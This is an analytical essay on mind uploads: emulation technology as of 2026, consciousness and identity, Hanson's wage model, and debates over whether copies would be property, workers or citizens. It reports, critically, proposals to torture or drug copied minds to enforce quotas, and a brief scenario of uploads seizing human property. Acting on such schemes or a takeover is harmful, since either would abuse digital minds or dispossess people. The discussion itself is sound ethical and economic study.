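# Mind uploads as property, workers or citizens in a post-singularity economy

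## What a digital person is and what it means to use one as an instrument

An upload is a human mind run as software. Nobody has made one yet. To do so, engineers would scan a particular person's brain, build a working model of it from the scan, and run the model on a computer. Neuroscientists usually call the result a whole brain emulation.

An upload would be a digital person if it kept the abilities that make us count a human as a person, such as reasoning, remembering, making plans and caring how they turn out. The wider term "digital mind" also covers AI systems that were not copied from a brain. A digital person would also be much like a computer file, in that whoever controlled the hardware could copy, pause, speed up, alter or delete it. A society with many uploads would have to decide whether they are property, hired workers or citizens.

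Writers on the subject mostly place that decision after the "singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word in a 1993 essay to mean the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. A post-singularity economy can also mean one in which minds run as software do most of the work and growth is far faster than today. Enough copies of ordinary human minds would make such an economy possible.

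### How an upload would be made

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), describes how a brain could be copied into a computer. Researchers study small pieces of brain, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, until they can predict how each kind of piece changes state in response to the signals it receives. Then they take apart one real brain and record every piece, its current state and its connections. A computer with this record and the rules for each kind of piece can calculate the state of every piece a moment later, then repeat the calculation for the next moment. If the rules are good enough, the simulation should answer a question or flinch from a pinprick much as the original brain would have.

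Uploading doesn't require a theory of how people think. Hanson, who now calls uploads "ems", compares it to porting software: a programmer who knows the language of a program can move it to a new machine without understanding what the program does. He expected this shortcut to matter because he assumed that designing an artificial intelligence from scratch would be very hard, so uploads would come first. That assumption now looks doubtful, because AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work. Uploads, if they come at all, will probably arrive in an economy full of AI. Because the shortcut doesn't require understanding how a mind works, the first people able to run an upload might have little idea how to change one safely.

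*Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), distinguishes destructive uploading from gradual uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it and record it layer by layer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons one at a time and take their places while the person stays awake. A nondestructive scan would leave the original brain intact, but Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could scan a brain this way in enough detail.

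### Where the technology stands in December 2026

Neuroscientists already map small brains by slicing and recording them. They cut the tissue into very thin sections, photograph each one under an electron microscope, and use software to stitch the images together and trace every neuron through them. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of all the neurons and the synapses between them.

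The earliest wiring map of a nervous system, from 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the whole brain of a female fruit fly, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 139,255 neurons in the completed version. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (September 2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, added a male fly, this time including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Their map has about 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* says the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

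A wiring diagram of a brain becomes a simulation only when someone adds rules for how the neurons behave and runs it. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes its brain as a published model of about 140,000 neurons, wired according to the connectome of a female fly. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, with the total gradually decaying, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes information between brain and body. Contact with sugar activates the taste neurons, activity spreads through the network, and the program reads a handful of output neurons to set speed, steering, grooming and feeding.

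Eon Systems' simulated fly is a long way from an uploaded fly. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands from brain to body, and Eon uses only a few of them. The leg movements come from separate controllers that engineers trained to imitate walking flies, so the brain model only steers. Eon states that learning, plasticity (the rewiring of a brain through use), hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are "largely missing". The lack of learning matters most for the economics of uploads, because a worker who cannot form memories cannot be trained for a job or even follow a conversation.

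The next large target is the mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that imaging one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, that correcting the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that the correction alone would take roughly 100,000 person-years, and the nonprofit E11 Bio (2024) puts it at more than 95% of the total cost. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about $100 million and five years, because researchers can expand the tissue enough to image it with ordinary light microscopes, label each neuron with its own colour code, and leave most of the correction to AI. The think tank IFP expects the cost to be nearer $30 million in the near future. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse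 brain.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts the cost of mapping at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, compared with $16,500 for the original worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If a mouse brain could be mapped for $100 million, and cost rose only in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. Even that would be a project for a large state, and the money would cover only the wiring diagram.

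Computing power looks like less of an obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University used a 14,000-GPU supercomputer to simulate 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time, at 1/120th of natural speed. But Asimov Press reports that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses a real one has.

Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, which began on 2 November 2026, would produce a model that predicts brain activity across many people, whereas an upload is a copy of one person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. In mid-November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit them, according to Chan (2026), in *University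 launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*. The scanners work from outside the skull and resolve detail of about a millimetre, but a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that combining two kinds of scan with records of behaviour could yield a model finer than either scan.

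No one knows how long uploads will take to develop. The Asimov Press essay calls it plausible that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. Anders Sandberg, co-author of a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, once estimated a 50% chance of this by 2064.

### Would an upload be conscious?

Arguments about how to treat uploads rely on two premises, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that an upload is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. The second is that the upload is the same person as the human who was scanned.

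Chalmers separates functionalists, who think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, from biological theorists, who think only living tissue can be conscious. His argument for functionalism starts from gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she sees and feels as before. If the final, all-silicon system is not conscious, her consciousness either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that one neuron makes the difference between a full mental life and none. He also finds it hard to believe that her consciousness faded, because at some stage she would have seen, say, only in black and white while sincerely insisting that she saw colours. He concludes that she most likely stays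 conscious throughout.

The argument depends on whether a mind could be so badly wrong about its own experience. A biological theorist can answer that the chips guarantee the person's reports will stay the same, so the reports are no evidence about her experience. The idea that experience and report can differ has some experimental support. In a classic experiment, people glimpse three rows of four letters. They can name nearly all of any one row when prompted for it, but only three or four letters when asked for everything. The philosopher Ned Block takes this to mean that people experience more than they can report, which would count against theories that equate consciousness with being available for report. But a few unreported letters fall far short of showing that a person could lose colour vision and sincerely deny it.

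The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) makes a more practical objection in *Everything and More*. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and the many other chemicals that change what a neuron does. These chemicals affect every neuron and synapse in the nematode, and decades after its wiring diagram appeared, biologists still understand little of what the connections do. Mandelbaum concludes that either consciousness depends on biology as such, or the parts that matter are smaller than neurons. The second possibility is compatible with Chalmers's argument, which already assumes that the copy includes whatever small parts are relevant. But it makes copying much harder and removes much of the appeal of a method that was supposed to work without deep understanding.

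Mandelbaum adds that an upload without feelings might be useless, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a mind that wanted nothing would not do its job. This applies to a crude copy made from a wiring diagram. A copy that behaved like the original would work whether or not it felt anything, and Hanson points out that many people would then believe it had feelings.

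Whether uploads are conscious matters for questions about pain, but not for economic questions such as what happens to wages, which depend only on how uploads behave. If uploads feel nothing, torturing one does it no harm, and deleting a copy after an afternoon's task is hard to distinguish from closing a program. The worry about minds designed to enjoy serving also changes if they enjoy nothing.

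### Would it be the same person?

Chalmers is less sure about identity. Suppose a scan leaves a man named Dave unharmed and produces an upload, DigiDave. It seems natural to say that the original man is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is someone new. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the body lives, it is hard to see why destroying the body would turn him into Dave. On this reasoning, a destructive scan kills the patient and creates a replica.

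Gradual replacement leads to the opposite answer. If 1% of Dave's brain were replaced each month for 100 months, no single month seems enough to end him, so he seems to survive the whole process. The same process could be sped up to take hours or seconds, and its limit is an instant destructive upload. It is hard to say at what speed Dave would die rather than survive.

An optimist can treat the first case as fission: Dave survives as both the man and the upload in the sense that matters, even though one thing cannot be strictly identical to two. A pessimist can reply that a person survives only because of the intermediate stages, just as a ship stays the same ship while its crew replaces the planks, but not when somebody builds a duplicate from scratch. Chalmers leans toward optimism, though he would hesitate before a destructive scan. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or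 leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation, which rebuilds the body from new matter, and 31% thought that the person dies.

Whether DigiDave is the same person as Dave determines whether he takes over Dave's savings, debts and marriage, and whether he is bound by contracts Dave signed before the scan. If DigiDave is someone else, a contract in which Dave sells the labour of his future copies sells the labour of other people. Identity also affects how serious deletion is. Ending one of a thousand near-identical copies might be a small loss if the person survives in the rest, but a killing if each copy is a person in its own right. Identity does not decide whether DigiDave has moral status, that is, whether his interests count for their own sake, because a conscious DigiDave would have such interests even if he were not Dave.

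### Using someone, and merely using someone

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in others, merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Because of the word "merely", this rule permits ordinary ways of using other people, such as a bakery employing a baker to make bread. The baker agreed to the job, gets paid for it and can leave, and the owner may not injure her to increase production. Her own purposes limit what the owner can do with her. An instrument, such as an oven, is something that people use for their own purposes without regard to its interests or consent. Slaveholders treated human beings as instruments.

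One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. The lender could not possibly agree to what the man is really doing. Asking whether a person could consent is a useful test in ordinary cases, but it is less reliable for uploads, because an owner could alter a mind until it said yes, or ask a hundred people and make a million copies of the one who agreed.

Kant also based the status of persons on their capacity to reason and set themselves ends, rather than on feeling. A Kantian might therefore owe respect to an upload that plainly reasons, even while its consciousness is in doubt. Someone who thinks that only suffering and enjoyment matter would first have to settle whether the upload is conscious.

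### Six control rights

Different parties can hold different kinds of control over an upload. In his writing on slavery, Hanson distinguishes power over someone's actions, over their income, and over whether they suffer pain. Control over an upload can also include the power to copy, edit or delete it. Employers have never been able to duplicate a worker or remove a worker's desire for time off. Deleting an upload differs from killing a human because a saved copy may remain. An upload also stops running when nobody pays for the hardware, energy and bandwidth it needs.

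Take an upload of a tax lawyer who runs on an accounting firm's servers. Here is one plausible version of each arrangement.

| Control over | Property | Labour | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The firm | The firm in agreed hours; the upload may quit | The upload, which may sell its hours as any citizen can |
| Income | The firm keeps the fees | The upload earns a wage and pays its running cost | The upload, after tax |
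| Pain | The firm | The contract forbids the firm to inflict it | Criminal law forbids anyone to inflict it |
| Copying | The firm | The upload and the firm, by agreement | The upload, within public limits |
| Editing | The firm | The upload, though a job may depend on it | The upload |
| Deletion | The firm | The upload, while it can pay to run | The upload; the state covers a minimum running cost |

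The lawyer may do the same tax returns in all three columns. Under the labour arrangement, losing her job could mean deletion, because she runs on her employer's machines. Her right to quit is worth little unless she can afford to run somewhere else. Citizenship removes that risk but makes copying a problem. A firm that owned her could make ten thousand copies of her overnight, while a state that gave every copy a vote would have good reason to stop her from doing the same.

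## Workers who can be copied: Hanson's upload economy

A law firm that wants another experienced lawyer must hire one from elsewhere or wait years while a junior learns. With uploads, it could copy a trained lawyer in minutes, and the copy would know everything the original knows. Hanson concluded in 1994 that in such an economy wages would fall to about the cost of running the computers, total wealth would still rise, and copies of a few people would do most of the work. His argument uses ordinary supply and demand, except that it assumes skilled workers can be produced as fast as hardware.

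### The contract lawyer's decision

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. To keep the case simple, Hanson assumes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and that she keeps whatever two people can't share, such as her job, her spouse and a painting she owns. The copy starts with only her memories and skills.

She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, meaning better for the copy than never existing. The copy can earn a contract lawyer's wage, so her decision depends on whether that wage, plus any savings she gives the copy, covers some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above the minimum, the copy doesn't need savings, because it can borrow the price of its new brain and body, repay the loan, and still be glad to be alive.

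The same reasoning applies to each further copy, which adds a lawyer to the market and pushes the wage down a little. She stops agreeing to new copies when the wage, after loan payments, reaches the lowest income she thinks makes a copy's life worthwhile. Other uploaded lawyers may have stopped much earlier, or refused to make copies at all, but their refusal doesn't keep the wage up while lenders can go on funding her. The wage ends near the minimum that the least demanding lawyer who can do the job will accept. More lawyers are working than before, but a large share are copies of her, and many of the others have lost their work.

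The argument fails if the willing uploads can agree to keep wages high. A clan, which is all the copies of one scanned person, might centralise its decisions about copying to do this, much as a software company sells its product for more than the cost of a download. But a clan can only do that while it has no rival. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage for a job is the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that type of work.

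The same applies to trades other than law. If a trade pays well and no upload has trained for it, a copy can borrow money to learn it, and later copies share the cost of the training. People would keep jobs that need a body for longer, so Hanson expected uploads to replace programmers before janitors.

### Why selection favours people who value a hard life

Hanson thinks copying would continue even after wages stopped being comfortable. Few people today who are good at their jobs would work for bare subsistence, but copying changes who the workers are. If one capable lawyer in a thousand is content to earn only what it costs to run her, she goes on making copies after the other 999 have stopped, and soon most lawyers share her attitude to work.

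Something similar could happen to ordinary humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century and are still a small minority. Children also take decades to grow up and often reject their parents' values, whereas a copy starts as an adult with exactly the values of the person it came from.

Lenders would speed this up. They want borrowers who will repay, so they would look for capable people with what Hanson calls "the most extreme and pliable values". He also mentions, without advocating it, that someone could try the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, on a saved mind, restarting from the same point until they got the worker they wanted.

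Hanson expects selection to favour whatever brings a line of copies the best long-term return, rather than a desire to be as poor as possible. An upload who copies herself wildly because she enjoys the company ends up with many copies and little money, and her clan shrinks in the long run. Selection would favour spending on skills and on leisure that makes the copies work better, and would remove spending on "frills" that don't pay for themselves. It would also favour people who are relaxed about a copy going broke and losing its hardware, and who think of this as something like forgetting a party because they were too drunk.

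Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, objected that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with hardly any personal life, and that Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people would then no longer hold. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that we still understand them well enough. This shows that humans can work such hours, but it is weaker evidence about uploads' values, because many of those men would have worked less if they could have afforded to, and selection would favour people who would keep working long hours anyway.

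### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are invented. Suppose 1,000 lawyers earn $50 an hour, and running an upload costs $1 an hour with loan payments included. Suppose also that the least demanding lawyer will make copies until the wage reaches $1. The number of lawyers at that point depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly clients respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the wage is w, then

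number of lawyers = 1,000 × (50 / w)^ε

If a lawyer costs $1 an hour, clients find many new uses for one when the elasticity is 2, but few when it is 0.5, because they need only a limited number of contracts drafted.

| | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers when the wage is $50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawyers when the wage is $1 | 2,500,000 | about 7,070 |
| All wages per hour, before | $50,000 | $50,000 |
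| All wages per hour, after | $2,500,000 | about $7,070 |
| Clients' gain per hour from cheaper law | $2,450,000 | about $86,000 |

The total wage bill can rise fiftyfold or fall by 86%, depending on demand. Either way, each lawyer earns $1 and spends all of it on staying switched on, so the money goes to the people who own the hardware, sell the electricity and made the loan. If the wage bill rises fiftyfold, owners of capital gain a very large new stream of income.

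While the wage is still falling, a copy earns more than it costs, by $19 an hour when the wage is $20. The copy, the original or the lender might get that money, depending on the contract, and if computers are scarce, their makers can take much of it by raising prices. A clan with no competitor would never let the wage fall to $1. With an elasticity of 2, it would profit most by stopping at 625,000 lawyers and charging $2, which would earn it $625,000 an hour after costs. An equally good second clan would then have a strong incentive to undercut it by charging $1.90.

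The original 1,000 lawyers together lose up to $49,000 an hour, which is less than the clients gain in either column. This is the sense in which Hanson says uploads could make almost everyone better off, but whether they do depends on what people own. If most humans hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, their investments can more than replace their lost wages. A human contract lawyer who owns no shares loses her income and has no investment gains to replace it.

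Hanson therefore advised his readers to diversify, for instance by trading a fraction of their future wages for other assets. If voters demanded action, he thought politicians should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban uploads, because a ban would give up the gains. He pointed out that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person.

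### What *The Age of Em* adds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expands the essay into a description of a whole society. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once companies have scanned 1,000 people whose uploads compete for jobs and have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans of copies, each known by a single name, like "John". Their members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and they work perhaps 12 hours a day. Copies that last only a few hours do much of the work.

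In Hanson's economy, an upload that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much hardware, so a subjective hour of thought costs about the same at any speed. Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical, which gives an upload nearly three years of experience in one calendar day. He chooses that figure because he expects the economy to double every month or so, with jobs changing as it grows. At a thousand times human speed, a month feels like about 83 years, long enough for a whole career before the worker's training goes out of date.

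The economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. It can't grow much faster partly because factories can make more machines but not more workers, a limit that uploads would remove. Hanson estimates that an upload economy would double every few weeks, based on how long factories need to produce their own mass in new equipment and on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. An economy that doubled every month would be about 17 million times larger after two years.

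Caplan called monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, and that something as simple as zoning could be enough. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps, and that a city or nation that removed the bottlenecks might quickly dominate the world. But two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third. The wage argument requires only that the supply of copies can grow faster than the demand for their work, so it doesn't depend on monthly doubling.

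Biological humans live on the margins of this world. They can no longer earn wages, but at first they own most of the capital, so they live like rich retirees. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes this period as short, because smarter uploads outcompete humans in business and wealth shifts to firms that uploads control.

Caplan worried that uploads might steal human property. If each generation of uploads has a 0.5% chance of seizing it, and about a hundred generations pass in one human year, humans have around a 40% chance of losing everything each year. Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He called a peaceful retirement for humans "a reasonable hope" that would depend on humans and uploads sharing the same legal and financial systems, and he expected the upload era to last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

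### Has history refuted the wage model?

Hanson's wage argument is a version of one Thomas Malthus made in 1798. Malthus held that population can grow faster than output, so wages sink to near subsistence. Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib, called this model "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans. People in rich countries grew richer and mostly had fewer children.

Caplan nevertheless thinks the model "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software, and he seems right. Malthus was wrong about modern humans because raising a child is slow and expensive, and many parents preferred a small family. Copying an upload is quick, a lender can pay for it, and copies of one willing person can fill a profession. A law against copying could still stop wages from falling, and the bioethicist James Hughes attacked the scenario on this point.

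### The debate with James Hughes

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes described Hanson's essay as a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006, and the two argued about it on a public mailing list that March and April. Hughes called the scenario a radical form of social Darwinism, in which uploads who want unions or a minimum wage die out and leave only those content with subsistence. He also doubted that ordinary people would get their share of the new wealth, since they already have little control over the elites who run their economies.

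Hanson protested that he had made a forecast, not a recommendation. Economists usually start with a simple model with little regulation, then add policies to see what changes. Hanson had written the essay over a Christmas break in his first year of graduate school, and had left out most policies because he was unsure about them.

Hanson argued that the only way to raise upload wages far above the cost of making an upload is to prevent most uploads from existing. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a legal minimum wage of $10 an hour would mean 25,000 lawyers instead of 2.5 million. Hughes accepted this and thought the trade-off worthwhile. He said that laws sending children to school instead of to work had also reduced the economic incentive to have children. He proposed limits on copying, a basic income, a cap of 50 working hours a week, and a rule that every upload spend at least 30%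 of its processing time on its own unpaid interests.

They disagreed more sharply about whom to help. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor, but Hanson replied that it wasn't clear who the poor would be. If a clan had a million members who each lived on $1 an hour, they would be among the poorest people in the world individually but among the richest as a group. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads but would also need far more to stay alive, and an upload that the law prevented from existing would have nothing.

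Hughes admitted that the question about clans was serious, and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating each copy as a separate person, because copies soon diverge.

Hanson was right that a tax law for clans must first define what counts as one taxpayer. But Hughes worried mainly about people who own nothing except their ability to work, and they are poor by almost any measure. Hanson's claim that nearly everyone could gain assumes that these people acquire shares before the transition, and Hughes was asking who would make sure they did.

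A minimum wage for uploads would also be hard to enforce. Suppose hardware costs $1 a year per upload and the law requires a wage of $100 a year. An upload who needs 10,000 workers could pay them $1 million a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000. His copies are unlikely to report him. Both men concluded that such a law would have to apply worldwide.

### Are poor but willing copies wronged?

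Hanson believes it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, and he is glad that other people created him. He also accepts what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of very good ones. Hughes answered that people who don't exist have no rights, and that nobody is obliged to create them.

That dispute is about whether a limit on copying harms anyone. A separate question is whether an existing copy can complain about how and on what terms she was created. There is a fair case that she can't, since she would never have lived without the loan, finds her life worthwhile, and remembers agreeing. Her poverty needn't be miserable either, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a mind, and Hanson's uploads need never go hungry or fall ill.

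Her consent is weaker than it looks, though, because she kept the job and the spouse while the copy got the debt. People may set a lower standard for a life that someone else will live, especially if a lender is paying them to agree. A fairer test would be whether she would still agree if she didn't know whether she would be the original or the copy.

"Better than never existing" is also a low standard. A parent can wrong a child by neglect even if the child is glad to be alive. But once the wage has fallen to the cost of running the copy, neither her employer nor her lender has much surplus to share with her. The clients and the owners of capital have that surplus, so a remedy would have to come from taxing them.

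The copies' contentment is evidence that their own lives go well, but not about how people who would have objected fare, because the process leaves those people out. An uploaded lawyer who never agreed to work for $1 an hour still loses her clients to someone who did, and when her savings run out she can't pay for her hardware. Her complaint is stronger than the copies' because she existed before the copying began, so even someone who thinks merely possible people don't count has to consider her.

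### If AI comes first

The model depends on human minds still being worth copying when copying becomes possible. Hanson assumed that uploads would come before human-level AI. He based this partly on his nine years in AI research and on later asking other veterans how far their specialties had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, which he told Gizmodo implied another two to four centuries. *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first uploads arrive. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that in 2019 he still put human-level AI at least a century away. His *When will computers be smarter than humans?* gives 2150 as a likely date.

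By late 2026 those forecasts look badly wrong. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Hanson had said the first uploads could earn a living in mathematics or novel-writing, since neither requires much of a body. Explosive growth may not need uploads either. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that the economist Anton Korinek thinks it could come within three years if AI research becomes fully automatic.

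Brain emulation has moved much more slowly. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* (2026) concludes that human-level AI will almost certainly come first, and that a first human upload would probably take another year or more even with that AI's help.

The same essay estimates that an upload would cost $40,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. A detailed simulation of one human brain has to hold several million gigabytes in memory, which takes about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour each. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours of that computing time. All the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads. They could think perhaps five times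 as fast as a human, far short of Hanson's figure of a thousand times.

Those are costs for an early and wasteful method. One well-known estimate of the computing a brain's thinking requires is up to a thousand times lower, and if the price fell in proportion, an upload would cost about $40 an hour. That is much less than a human lawyer costs, but an upload at that price still couldn't compete with an AI system that does the same work for pennies.

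Hanson answers this in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, written after the book. He points out that old technologies often survive for a long time beside better ones. We still walk, although we have cars, and we still build with wood. AI's great advantage, he argues, is that its hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same, but uploads would run on that hardware too. Mental work is so varied that uploaded human minds should stay competitive at many tasks and even win some back. He thinks the book would still be a useful guide if uploads earned only 10% of world income. He put the chance that the book will prove a useful guide at 80%, up from 5% in the book itself.

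But walking survives because it's cheap and nearly everyone has legs. Uploads would survive as workers only if copied brains did some tasks better than AI on the same amount of hardware, and those tasks are getting harder to name. The brain evolved from the materials available, and much of its activity has nothing to do with office work. Hanson also assumes that no single team will suddenly invent human-level AI. Steady progress by many teams would have the same effect if it led to human-level AI before uploading was possible.

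Suppose, using the invented figures again, that AI drafts contracts for 10 cents an hour. An upload who costs $1 an hour to run can't compete, even if she charges only enough to cover her running costs. No lender will pay for a copy of her, so the population explosion never starts. AI agents take the place of the copied workers, as Ozyrus argued in *Welcome to the Decade of Em* when the first crude agents appeared. Human wages come under the same pressure as in Hanson's model, so his advice to own something besides one's labour still holds, as he noted in a 1994 footnote.

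Some demand for uploads would remain. A family might want a particular person back, or a company might want its founder's judgment. Asimov Press suggests that scientists could use brain models to study how brains solve problems and to run experiments before trying them on living subjects, though an upload used this way would be more a specimen than a worker.

In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview by Patel, the economist Alex Imas expects people to keep paying for services they value partly because a human is involved. He thinks this work will stay valuable because humans are naturally scarce, but uploads are not. If customers don't accept an upload as human, she gets none of this work. If they do, her copies can flood this market too, and the wage again falls to the cost of running an upload. Only someone whom customers want by name, and who strictly limits the number of her copies,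 could charge much more.

Most uploads in such an economy would therefore live on savings or support from relatives, a charity or the state, rather than on wages. They would avoid the competition that drives wages down to subsistence in Hanson's account. But an upload without savings would depend on whoever pays for her hardware, and would have no labour to withhold if they treated her badly.

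## Would uploads be slaves? The dispute between Caplan and Hanson

In Hanson's wage model, uploads own themselves. The contract lawyer decides whether to make a copy, and the copy signs for her own loan and keeps her own wage. Caplan thinks most uploads would never get those choices. He and Hanson argued about this on their blogs in June and July 2016, and Caplan ended up predicting that a large majority of uploads would be "effectively slaves".

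### Caplan's argument

Employers today rarely use pain to motivate skilled workers, and Hanson had taken this as a sign that pain doesn't work well. In his first review for Econlib, Caplan argued instead that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb quickly.

On 19 July Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps:

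1. Most people wouldn't see uploads as human, and neither would the law, because human sympathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other.
2. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. A selfish owner has only one reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that he doesn't know how much they can do.
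4. Copying gives him that knowledge. He starts a few dozen copies, makes them work for their lives, and sees what they achieve. Then he threatens every later copy with horrible pain if she does less.
5. Human control would last, because treating uploads well would cost more and more as the economy grew, and because owners would have bred them for docility, as farmers do with livestock.

The third step depends on arithmetic about quotas. In a June 2016 post for Econlib, Caplan had imagined an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile. That owner would have to kill 90% of his workers. Owners who couldn't tell laziness from inability therefore did better with lower quotas and some rewards. But if all the workers are copies of one lawyer, the owner knows that each can match what the others did in the trial, so he can set a high quota and expect nearly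 all of them to meet it.

Caplan calls this a great outcome because he doubts that uploads would be conscious. He expects that humans would be rich and safe and that the uploads would feel nothing. His prediction doesn't depend on this doubt, because a threat works on any upload that behaves as though it feels pain. His approval does depend on it, because if uploads can suffer, the fourth step is a plan to torture people to find out how hard they can work.

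### Hanson's four packages

Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and replied in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He defines a slave as someone who has no control over her own pain, actions or income. Owners hold the rights to control all three but have used them in quite different ways, which Hanson sorts into four packages.

| Package | How it works | Examples |
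|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner dictates the work, keeps the income and threatens pain | Silver miners, cotton pickers |
| Mixed control | The worker decides the details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income | Domestic slaves, slaves in complex jobs |
| Debt | The worker chooses her job and home but owes fixed payments or a share of her income | Many slaves in southern US cities, sharecroppers |
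| Ransom | The owner sells the rights back to the worker or her associates, often on credit | A slave whose relatives buy her freedom |

Full control suits work an overseer can measure. He can weigh a day's cotton, but he can't easily tell whether a lawyer has thought of everything that might go wrong with a contract. She knows more about her work than he does, could ruin it without his noticing, and does it better if she cares about the result. Hanson concludes that owners of such workers earn more by giving them discretion and a share of the proceeds. Once they do, owning the worker adds little, and he thinks "debt should be good enough". He also points out that poor people have sometimes sold themselves or their children into slavery to avoid starving, whereas a poor upload could stay free by running more slowly on less hardware.

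Hanson accepts that full control of uploads would be profitable in some jobs, and that owners could fill all of those jobs with copies of a single enslaved upload. But he expects such jobs to be a small part of the economy.

The milder packages are less reassuring for uploads than for humans. Hanson says a worker in the mixed package is more like a slave the harder it is for her to change jobs, and an upload may have no other computer to run on. An upload who defaults on a debt can lose the computer that runs her, where a human would lose her house. Hanson's three rights also don't cover copying, editing or deletion, so an upload could be free to choose her work while someone else held a copy of her mind.

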